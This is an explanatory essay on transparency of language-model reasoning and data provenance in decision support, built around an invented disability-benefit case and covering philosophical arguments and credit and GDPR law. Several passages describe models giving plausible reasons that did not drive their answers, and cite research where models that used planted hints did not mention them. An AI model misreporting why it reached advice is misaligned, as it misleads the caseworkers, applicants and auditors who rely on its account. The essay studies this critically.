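# Transparency of AI reasoning and data provenance in decision support

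## How AI systems give advice, reasons and sources

Decision support is software that advises a person who remains responsible for the decision. Banks have long used it to score loan applications, and hospitals to warn of drug interactions. More and more of it now runs on language models, programs that generate text. Unlike a credit score, their advice comes with a fluent paragraph of reasons, often followed by a list of documents. Transparency here means that the people who use the advice, or are affected by it, can find out how the system reached it and where its information came from. Provenance is the record of that information's origin and what happened to it along the way.

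Benefits offices are one place where this matters. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official record from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, describes a language-model tool that goes through incoming letters, flags people who may be vulnerable and gives a rationale under set themes such as mental health. A proposed assistant for the same department's caseworkers won £50,000 of technical support in May 2026, according to Horton (2026), in *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge*. In the United States, officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that AI only supports the work. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* sets that assurance beside a report by the department's inspector general, which found that 8,000 automated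 pension decisions or letters left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. (FedScoop does not specify what kind of automation produced them.)

The officials are right to distinguish supporting a decision from making one. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that most so-called decision tools only recommend a change to a person's situation, and somebody then decides whether to make it. But they add that the resulting decisions are no less consequential. A busy official who mostly follows the advice passes its mistakes on.

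### A benefits case

Suppose a caseworker has to decide whether an applicant qualifies for a disability benefit. The agency has given the caseworker an assistant built on a language model, and the assistant takes in four documents:

- a medical report, which describes chronic pain and says that on about four days a week the applicant cannot stand for more than ten minutes;
- a letter from the employer, which says that the applicant worked full shifts until the spring;
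- the agency's guideline, under which a limitation counts if it is present on more than half of days;
- an earlier decision, in which the agency refused the same applicant two years ago.

The assistant recommends refusing the application. Its stated reason is that the applicant worked full shifts until recently, so the limitation cannot be present on most days. It gives a confidence of 85% and cites the employer's letter and the guideline, but does not mention the earlier refusal.

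The case is invented, but nothing in it is unusual. The evidence conflicts, the advice is defensible, and the AI system fails to mention a document that could have influenced that advice.

### From a question to an answer

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The computation uses billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets during training. The developer first trains the model to predict vast amounts of text, then adjusts it towards answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks.

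This procedure keeps no record of reasons. If the caseworker types "why did you recommend refusal?", the model produces its reply the same way it produced the recommendation, one token at a time from the conversation so far. The caseworker can't tell from the reply alone whether it draws on whatever drove the recommendation or is just the sort of thing people usually write when asked to defend a refusal.

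Many current systems write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length. OpenAI says this text runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The software developer Armin Ronacher complains that the industry has made these traces sound exotic when they "really are just text", separated from the answer by markers.

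Still, a model can use this text to work out its answer, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, and finds that 21 goes into 147 exactly. Each line supplies a number that the next line needs, and a reader can check every one. A reader can't check the benefits case this way, because "The applicant managed full shifts, so the limitation is not present on most days" is a judgement, and the model could have reached the same conclusion whether or not it wrote that sentence first.

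Most users of commercial systems never see the raw chain of thought. Anthropic returns at most a summary, written by a different model, and its newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary if the application's developer asks for one. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which the developer has to switch summaries on. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives instructions to those who run its open-weight model themselves and can therefore read the raw text, which the company's hosted models do not show.

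*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The reasoning summaries often came back empty, even though the bill listed tokens for internal reasoning. The study scored only the final assessments because the summaries were compressed and possibly unfaithful, and so could not be scored reliably. A caseworker who reads such a summary is relying on the chain of thought to reflect what drove the answer, and on the summary to reflect the chain of thought.

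The office also has to give the model the applicant's file, since the model's weights contain no copy of it. It can paste in whole documents or use retrieval, a search step that finds relevant text and places it in the model's input next to the question. OpenAI lists three common retrieval methods: a keyword search, a structured query to a database, and a semantic search that returns chunks of text. For semantic search, software turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings, and returns the passages closest to the question. If the search returns only page one of the medical report and the sentence about four days a week is on page three, that sentence cannot affect the answer. Even a passage that is in the input may not affect the answer.

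### What appears on the screen

The caseworker sees four things, and it is worth keeping them apart because each can be sound while the others are not.

The recommendation is "refuse", which may be right or wrong regardless of how good the reasons for it are. The stated reasons are the sentences about full shifts. These might come from the answer itself, a raw chain of thought or a summary of one, and products do not always make clear which. The cited sources are the employer's letter and the guideline. The model may have written those citations as it composed the answer, or separate software may have matched documents to the sentences afterwards.

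A conventional credit model outputs a probability, which the bank estimates from the records of past borrowers. A language model's confidence figure, such as the assistant's 85%, can have quite different origins. The model may have written "85%" because that was likely text at that point. Or the software may have calculated the figure from the token probabilities, or by asking the model the question twenty times and counting how often the answer was refusal. These numbers measure different things, and the caseworker cannot use any of them to judge how often the assistant is right about disability claims until somebody compares its figures with outcomes.

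### Explanation and justification, faithfulness and plausibility

Philosophers have long distinguished between a reason that favours an action and the reason someone acts, and this distinction helps with the reasons an AI system gives for its advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates it with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it benefits her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The obesity argument would still be a good one, even though it isn't why she acted.

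For software, an explanation is an account of what caused the system to give this output, and a justification consists of reasons that support the output, whether or not they caused it. Tajouri and colleagues draw much the same line: explanations describe how someone reached a decision, and justifications aim to make it acceptable. Their worked example is a credit score. The model starts from its average output of 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3, and a stable job takes off 0.1, which gives

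0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The applicant's total is above the bank's threshold, so the bank turns the applicant down. The total explains the refusal but doesn't justify it, because someone still has to argue that the bank may fairly hold the applicant's defaults against them. A language model's paragraph of reasons usually reads as a justification, perhaps a decent one, and the reader then takes it for an explanation as well.

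A second pair of terms applies to explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Suppose the assistant still recommends refusal in the benefits case when the caseworker removes the employer's letter, but recommends an award when the caseworker restores the letter and removes the earlier decision. The paragraph about full shifts was then plausible but not faithful, because the recommendation depended on the earlier refusal. "Refuse, because the agency refused last time" would have been faithful but unconvincing. It would also have been far more useful to the caseworker, who would have seen immediately that the advice was worthless. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation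 "may be the worst-case scenario".

There is some reason to expect language models to give explanations that are convincing but don't reflect how they reached their answers. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings works against faithful self-explanation, and they note that most evaluations of these explanations measure plausibility. Their suspicion is a conjecture, but a natural one, since raters can see whether a reason is convincing but not whether it matches the model's computation. Researchers have also planted hints in questions and found that models that used a hint often did not mention it, as Alona Fyshe recounts in Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026).

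Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define because nobody can directly compare a model's explanation with its decision process. Researchers instead rely on proxies, such as deleting a document and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, stresses that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. A smaller problem is that the term has two senses. Research on hallucination, meaning invented content, often calls an output faithful when it sticks to the input, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that many researchers confuse this with faithfulness to the model's decision process. For example, an assistant could summarise the medical report without error and still misreport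 why it recommended refusal.

### Two kinds of provenance

Suppose the assistant had added that conditions of this type usually improve within two years. None of the four documents contains that claim, so it must come from the model's training data, and the caseworker has no page to check it against.

The information in an answer can come from documents the model read while answering or from its training data. A person may have pasted the documents in, or a search may have retrieved them. The agency can record which passages were available to the model, but this record does not show how much each one influenced the answer. For training data, the developer may be the only one who knows what was included, and even the developer cannot simply look up which texts contributed to a particular sentence. The two sources also mix, because the model interprets the medical report using whatever it learned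 about chronic pain in training.

A citation can support an AI system's answer without showing what led the system to give it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two techniques that are both called "attribution". Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports the output. Contributive attribution looks for training sources that influenced the model, typically by scoring every training example for its importance to that output. In the paper's example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page with the same figure corroborates the answer even if the model never saw that page, but it does little to explain why the model produced the number. Methods for tracing influence sometimes flag training texts whose content has nothing to do with the question.

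If an AI assistant misstates a guideline, checking its answer against the guideline will catch the error. Finding out why the assistant keeps making that error may require searching its training data.

### Who needs to know what

Different people need different parts of this information, so an account that serves one person may be useless to another. The benefits case involves five parties.

| Party | Part in the case | What they need to know |
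|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds and trains the model | Whether stated reasons match what drives the answers across many cases, and which training data lie behind recurring errors |
| Deployer (the benefits agency) | Chooses the assistant and connects it to the files | How it performs on the agency's own kind of case, what the search step returned, and whether staff see raw reasoning or a summary |
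| Caseworker | Makes the decision and answers for it | Which document moved this recommendation, what the answer left out, and where to check |
| Applicant | Receives or loses the benefit | That an assistant took part, what evidence counted against the claim, and enough of the reasoning to dispute it |
| Court or auditor | Reviews the decision afterwards | The documents, the model version, the output, and what the caseworker did with it |

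Tajouri and colleagues separate expert explanations, which help specialists debug and validate a system, from popularised ones, which aim to justify a decision to lay readers or build their trust. The aim of building trust should worry an applicant a little, since an explanation can build trust without being true. Schmude and colleagues (2025) distinguish explainability, which helps people understand a decision, from contestability, which lets them challenge and appeal it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need a decision's rationale, as well as an account of the system, to contest it. A diagram of how retrieval works would not help the applicant in the benefits case. Knowing that the system relied on the employer's letter would help, because the applicant could reply that the employer had quietly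 provided a chair.

In practice, applicants tend to be told the least. Asylum seekers in Britain may correct the record of their interview but may not see the AI-written summary that the decision maker reads, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the scheme. The Home Office checked 203 of those summaries, and 45 failed. Agencies sometimes withhold information for reasons other than convenience. The Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks benefit claims for review, and it keeps some of the criteria confidential to protect the benefit system, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

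The caseworker is accountable for the decision, which means having to explain and justify it to someone who can question it and impose consequences. If the applicant appeals, the caseworker will have to say why the agency refused, and will most naturally repeat the assistant's paragraph about full shifts. The assistant gave the employer's letter as its reason for recommending refusal, but the letter may not be why it did so.

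## The ethical arguments for and against requiring explanations

An applicant may receive a reason that would justify a refusal but played no part in the decision. Whether this wrongs the applicant depends on what explanations are for, and philosophers disagree about their purpose. Most of these philosophers had credit and risk scores in mind, and some of their arguments apply to language models better than others do.

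### What applicants need to act for themselves

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from an interest in "informed self-advocacy". This means being able to tell decision-makers what one needs, to plan around the rules, and to challenge mistakes. The argument runs:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever an institution has power over them and they cannot realistically avoid it.
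2. Opaque rules and opaque software threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

A benefits agency is a clear case, since someone who needs a disability benefit has nowhere else to apply.

Vredenburgh argues that bare evidence of unfairness is not an adequate substitute for an explanation, citing the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a string of low-skilled jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on the personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father with legal training, and they would learn nothing from a "red" score.

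Vredenburgh's demands are fairly modest. On this view, decision-makers owe people the rule, the reasons for it, and general information about how someone can come to satisfy it, but usually not an account of what moved the official in a particular case. They also owe people access to free experts, a role that caseworkers have traditionally filled. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and had no caseworker to ask which signature was missing. An AI assistant makes this expert help harder to provide, because the caseworker may know only what the assistant wrote.

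The explanation also has to be true. An applicant who believed the paragraph about full shifts might spend weeks collecting proof of sick days, even though the earlier refusal was the actual reason. Older systems often followed a general rule that could be accurately described. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent people debt notices after spreading their annual income evenly over the year, which made it look as if seasonal workers had been overpaid benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could contest their notices without learning more about how the system had handled their own files. A language model has no comparable rule to publish. The agency can publish its guideline, but that doesn't show that the assistant follows it.

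Recent critics doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to explanations. Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, agree that useful explanations must be reliable and open to independent checks. But they argue that these demands conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where people have to discover the right criteria as they go. Where organisations do owe detailed explanations, Cordasco and Véliz base the duty on legality, fairness and trust. Their objection applies less to a disability claim, where the agency sets most of the criteria in advance, although no guideline settles whether to believe the doctor or the employer.

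Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a right to an explanation is in most cases superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to get what people want from it. They make an exception for cases where only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider these too rare to support a right. Such cases may be less rare with language models, because an assistant that can write a plausible reason for any refusal makes unjustified refusals harder to spot.

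### What the powerful owe the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, shifts attention from the applicant to everyone else:

1. Barring some overwhelming justification, people may exercise power over others only by proper procedures and with the authority to do so.
2. Neither condition holds unless the political community can find out whether it holds.
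3. When power runs through opaque software, the community can find this out only if the powerful can explain their decisions.
4. So they must be able to explain them.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Lazar supports it by imagining a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. Nobody can tell this constable from an impostor, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

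On this view, the agency owes explanations mainly to the political community. It does not have to give every applicant an explanation, as long as it can produce one on request, and it can often meet its duty by explaining the system as a whole.

Lazar also argues that a justification alone is not enough. A good argument for refusing the applicant shows at most that the refusal was acceptable. It does not show whether the agency followed its own rules, relied on proper evidence and treated like cases alike, or whether it was just lucky. If the assistant recommends the right outcome because of an irrelevant document, the next applicant is at risk. The public therefore needs a faithful explanation of the system as a whole, including whether it responds to things that matter and whether a trivial change to the file would reverse its answer.

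Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that officials respect people's agency partly by giving them adequate reasons, and that relying on inscrutable predictions compromises that respect. They worry that agencies will gradually shrink the part of public life that anyone can explain. A fluent AI assistant could hide this process, because officials would be giving more reasons than before.

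### Answering for a decision

Accountability is another reason to require explanations. In Mark Bovens's widely used 2007 definition, the "forum" is whoever questions the decision-maker. If the forum receives a false account, it will question the wrong person about the wrong thing. So a decision-maker who hands part of a decision to software must still be able to give a true account of the decision.

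In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues wanted an explanation to show which factors mattered most, whether changing a given factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases had different outcomes. An investigator can often answer these causal questions without examining the model's internals, by changing the input data and rerunning the model.

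Caseworkers also have a duty not to act on advice they have no means of assessing. They are accountable for the decisions they sign, and nobody can properly answer for a judgement they have not formed, or form one from advice they cannot assess.

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, objects to using language models to draft legal rulings. Nevada planned to use a Google cloud service to draft rulings in unemployment benefit appeals from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review each draft, and the state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Defenders of such schemes compare the model to a law clerk. Pasquale replies that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has some experience of, while the model predicts words. He also argues that a decision-maker ought to engage with what the applicant submitted, which nobody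 can do through a summary.

For Pasquale, the referee would still have to do the thinking even if the assistant reported perfectly what had influenced its output. This requirement seems right for the core of a disputed claim, but it would be too strict for every step. Officials routinely rely on judgments they can't assess themselves. The caseworker in the benefits case can't check the doctor's diagnosis, but accepts it because doctors have training and a record of getting diagnoses right.

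### Reliability as an alternative

A good record may be all anyone should ask of an AI system. Alex John London argues this for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without a settled account of why it helps, because they had good evidence that the drugs worked. If a diagnostic system has comparable evidence behind it, London sees little reason to give up accuracy for an explanation.

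Lazar replies that medicine has three features that make opacity tolerable: researchers can measure whether a treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Benefits decisions fall short on all three. An agency can't run a trial to find out who truly qualifies, because in disputed cases the answer depends largely on officials' own judgements. If it scores the assistant against past decisions, an assistant that repeats the mistakes in those decisions will get a perfect score. An agency that has to save money also has somewhat different interests from the applicant.

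Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offer a more general theory in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They hold that a doctor may believe an output if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, and that testing, expert knowledge and a history of success can establish this without opening the black box. (They add that a reliable output still does not settle what the doctor should do for the patient.)

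Reliability is measured across many cases, so it can hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 claims, 50 of them from people with fluctuating conditions. It gets 30 of those 50 wrong, and 20 of the other 950. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy for people with fluctuating conditions is 40%. The agency should publish accuracy for each kind of condition, as a defender of reliability would say, but somebody first has to suspect that fluctuating conditions are the problem. Accurate explanations of a few wrong refusals can raise that suspicion.

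In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argue that doctors can't use existing explanation methods to judge whether to trust a single output. A heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight one corner of a lung, but it doesn't show whether the system responded to a sign of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant, and doctors tend to assume it was the pneumonia. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, and consider explanation methods more useful to developers looking for faults.

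A language model's written explanation is easier to read than a heat map because it describes in words what supposedly mattered, but it is no more likely to be true. The failure of current methods shows only that explanations are hard to get. One could equally conclude that agencies should keep these systems out of decisions that call for an explanation.

In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use models that are readable from the start whenever the stakes are high. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, quotes the core of her argument, which is that an explanation that matched the original model completely would be that model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation may therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the reader can't tell which. Rudin also denies that readable models are always less accurate.

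The agency wanted a language model because simple models can't read letters, but it could divide the work. The assistant would only extract the number of bad days from the medical report, four out of seven, and show the sentence that gives it. A one-line rule would then compare 4/7, or about 57%, with the guideline's threshold of one half, and the limitation would count. The caseworker could check both steps, and would still decide whether to believe the doctor or the employer, as they should.

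Other critics of explanation look for substitutes outside the model. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that something other than access to an algorithm's inner workings would better serve fairness, contestability and planning. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. An agency that followed this advice would learn a lot about its assistant, but an applicant would still not know which document to dispute.

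### Secrecy and gaming

Companies object that explanations would expose trade secrets, and agencies object that explanations would help people cheat. The trade secret objection is weak against most of the demands above. For example, an applicant who wants to know which document counted against their claim does not need the model's weights. Where secrecy does prevent an explanation, Vredenburgh sees reason to reconsider how far the law should protect it.

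Gaming is a more serious worry. If the Department for Work and Pensions published its criteria for picking claims to review, some people would adapt to them. Lazar accepts this, but points out that a duty to the public does not always require telling the person concerned. A military that uses AI against an enemy owes an explanation to the civilians it acts for, not to the enemy, and owes it through trusted representatives in a secure setting. Similarly, a department could show its criteria to an independent auditor while withholding them from claimants. In the benefits case, an explanation would give the applicant hardly anything to game. An applicant who learns that the employer's letter mattered will send more evidence about the job, which the agency should want.

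### Are people any better at explaining themselves?

Human officials also give reasons for their decisions, but psychologists have long doubted such explanations. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and when the experimenters raised it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Peters recounts a later experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Most people did not notice the switch and gave sincere reasons for a choice they had not made.

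Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use other psychological evidence to make a similar point about officials. Publicity about a case seems to sway judges much as it sways jurors, and a well-dressed applicant has a better chance with a human lender. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their argument like this:

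1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to complain that they should be more transparent.
3. So the complaint is a mistake.

Zerilli and colleagues do support some form of right to explanation, but they object to demands for a system's inner workings. In 2018 a House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delay. Zerilli and colleagues reply that no judge could pass such a test. We can explain that Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house without describing her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour through beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues think software should offer explanations at the same level,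 such as telling a driver that they would have qualified for cheaper insurance if they had driven less at night. They think the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine is deciding. They would accept a stricter standard for machines if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after the aircraft's software pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. To prevent another crash, engineers need to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing does not help them. People can inspect and redesign software in ways that they can't with brains, and this gives them more responsibility for how it behaves.

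They also doubt that everyday reasons are always available. An image classifier might, for example, recognise dogs by combining the values of 1,200 pixels arithmetically, in a way that may correspond to nothing anyone can put into words. A description in everyday terms would be an approximation, and nobody could confirm that it captured what the system was using.

Requiring only the sort of reasons people give still means requiring reasons that fit what the system does. This applies to language models too, although they seem an easier case for Zerilli and colleagues because they state their reasons in ordinary English. Günther and Kasirzadeh stress that, on Dennett's account, attributing a belief to a system explains its behaviour only if it helps to predict that behaviour. The paragraph about full shifts implies that the recommendation should change when the caseworker removes the employer's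 letter, but the recommendation stayed the same. By the standard of the intentional stance, the paragraph therefore does not explain the recommendation.

Peters also notes that people often commit themselves to the reasons they give and then act accordingly. A caseworker who tells a colleague "I refused because of the work history" will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant with that history in the same way, so the reason comes to describe the caseworker's decisions more accurately. Peters contrasts this with separate programs that explain a model's outputs, which make no such commitment. Language models fall somewhere in between. A reason that the assistant has written stays in the conversation and can influence what it writes next, but it doesn't carry over to a new conversation about another case unless the software saves it.

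Hill disputes the inference in the second premise, arguing that even if people and AI systems are equally opaque, the hidden workings of AI systems may be more dangerous. Human thinking is fairly uniform, and people have had a long time to learn its faults. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, so they may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for.

The double-standard argument succeeds against anyone who wants a complete causal history of every output, but it does not show that made-up reasons are acceptable from a machine because people make them up too. Institutions keep records, hear appeals and compare outcomes across cases because they already distrust the reasons officials give. Peters reports the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's argument that such checks may compensate for the limits of individual minds. Agencies can apply the same checks to an assistant, and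 they have more reason to, because one assistant can repeat the same fault in every office that uses it.

### Which purposes need a faithful explanation

Some of these arguments support requiring a faithful explanation, while others support requiring only a justification that someone can check against the documents and the rules.

| Ground for the demand | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | A checkable justification for each decision, and a true general account of how the agency decides |
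| Public legitimacy (Lazar) | A faithful account of how the system behaves, available on demand |
| Accountability (Bovens, Doshi-Velez) | A faithful account of what influenced the decision and who contributed to it |
| The professional's duty | A checkable justification with its sources, and time to check it |
| Reliability (London, Durán and Jongsma) | Measured results, with or without reasons |

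If the appeal panel decides the applicant's claim afresh, a justification that can be checked is usually enough. The applicant can point to the medical report, show that four days in seven is more than half, and explain that the employer had provided a chair. The panel does not need to know what influenced the assistant, because it is replacing the decision.

The position changes if the reviewing body defers to the original finding. Pasquale notes that experts in Nevada warned that a court could not substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so a careless referee might sign an error that nobody could later undo. An applicant facing this kind of review may have to challenge how the agency reached its finding. To do so, the applicant needs a true account of the process, including whether the caseworker read the report and whether the old refusal led to the new one. Without that account,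 the applicant could answer the employer's letter perfectly and still not address the real reason for the decision.

Discrimination is different because each refusal can have a respectable justification. Suppose the agency awards the benefit to 600 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 420 of 1,000 from another. The second group's rate is 70% of the first's. In hiring, American regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, and Vredenburgh cites this as a case where a statistical pattern should trigger a demand for an explanation. The figures alone don't establish the cause, since the groups might differ in their medical conditions. To investigate the assistant's part, the agency could submit the same files with only the applicant's name changed. If the recommendations change too, the name made a difference, regardless of the reasons the assistant gives. The agency therefore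 needs to know what caused the recommendations, but it can learn this from tests and would be unwise to rely on the assistant's own account.

Assigning blame depends most heavily on whether the explanation is faithful. Suppose the refusal was wrong and cost the applicant months of income. If the search step returned only the first page of the medical report, the fault lies with whoever set up the search. If the assistant had the whole report but followed the earlier refusal, the agency should answer for supplying that refusal without testing its effect, and the developer may share the blame if it knew of the tendency and did not disclose it. A third possibility is that the assistant warned that the documents conflicted and the caseworker ignored the warning. The paragraph about full shifts could be identical in all three cases.

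Good records would make it possible to tell some of them apart, since a log can show which pages the assistant received, what it wrote and what the caseworker changed. Somebody has to run tests or examine the model to learn whether the report influenced what the assistant wrote.

### Knowing whose word it is

There would be an ethical reason to disclose the provenance of information even if every AI system explained its reasoning perfectly. Much of what the caseworker knows about the applicant is testimony from others, such as a doctor or an employer. Philosophers disagree about when people may believe what others tell them. Followers of David Hume require positive evidence that the speaker is reliable, while followers of Thomas Reid allow trust by default until there is some reason for doubt. On both views, the hearer needs to know who is speaking, whether to check the speaker's track record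 or to notice reasons for doubt.

A caseworker should weigh the statement "The applicant worked full shifts until the spring" differently depending on whether it comes from the applicant, a payroll record, or an employer in a dispute with the applicant over sick pay. If the assistant's summary leaves out the source, the caseworker can't do this. An applicant who doesn't know who spoke against them also can't explain why that person might be mistaken or hostile. Pasquale draws on an Australian judgment that required a minister to understand who was making the representations, as well as what they said.

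Provenance also guards against counting the same source twice. Suppose the agency based its refusal two years ago on an earlier letter from the same employer. The assistant now has two documents against the applicant that seem to support each other independently, but both rely on one person's word. Only a record of where each claim came from will reveal this.

A citation that merely corroborates the answer can be enough for this purpose, since the caseworker can read the cited page and rely on that. But it won't show whether an improper source influenced the recommendation. Lazar extends the point to training data, and wants agencies to disclose it so that the public can judge whether it is legitimate evidence for the decision.

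Claims that come from training data are the hardest to treat as testimony. The assistant's remark that such conditions usually improve within two years may come from a medical textbook, an insurer's website or thousands of texts. The caseworker can ring the doctor and ask what "about four days a week" means, but no one is similarly answerable for the claim about two years. Until the caseworker finds a source for that claim, it should not count against the applicant.

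## What laws and courts have required

Legislatures and courts have had to settle parts of this dispute, mostly for credit scores and risk scores, and often before language models existed. Their rules show what institutions found they needed once people challenged decisions. The rules differ in who must disclose what to whom, and in whether a plausible explanation would be enough if it didn't describe what drove the decision.

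### Reasons for refusing credit

The American rule on credit refusals is the oldest discussed here and the strictest about accuracy. Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific reasons or say that the applicant may ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach its minimum score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender may not leave out a main reason just because it is embarrassing.

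Lenders do have some choice in how they pick the reasons. The commentary accepts several methods for a points-based score. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and another uses the average for all applicants. In this invented example the two methods give different answers:

| Factor | This applicant | Average, those who just passed | Average, all applicants |
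|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 35 |
| Years in current job | 10 | 20 | 17 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 17 | 20 |

Even a faithful explanation of a score depends on which comparison somebody chose. Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant falls 8 points short on income, 10 on years in the job and 2 on debt, so the main reason is the short time in the job. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 15, 7 and 5, so the main reason is income. Both explanations are true, but an applicant given the first would wait a year before reapplying, while one given the second would look for better-paid work.

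A language model has no table of points to subtract. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules for many lenders, issued guidance saying that the duty applies however complicated the model is. It also warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so a lender has to be able to validate them. The Bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B and doesn't depend on guidance. A lender that copied a model's paragraph of reasons into a refusal letter would comply only if those reasons were accurate.

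A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, deals with provenance. A lender that relied on a credit report must give the applicant a notice naming the agency that supplied it. The notice must also state that the agency did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

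In the European Union, the main requirements come from two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them, people can generally contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process their personal data.

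For years lawyers disagreed about how much information that meant. The EU's Court of Justice gave its main answer in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian phone company had refused the contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet withheld some information as a trade secret, according to a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox (2025).

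According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court ruled that the controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

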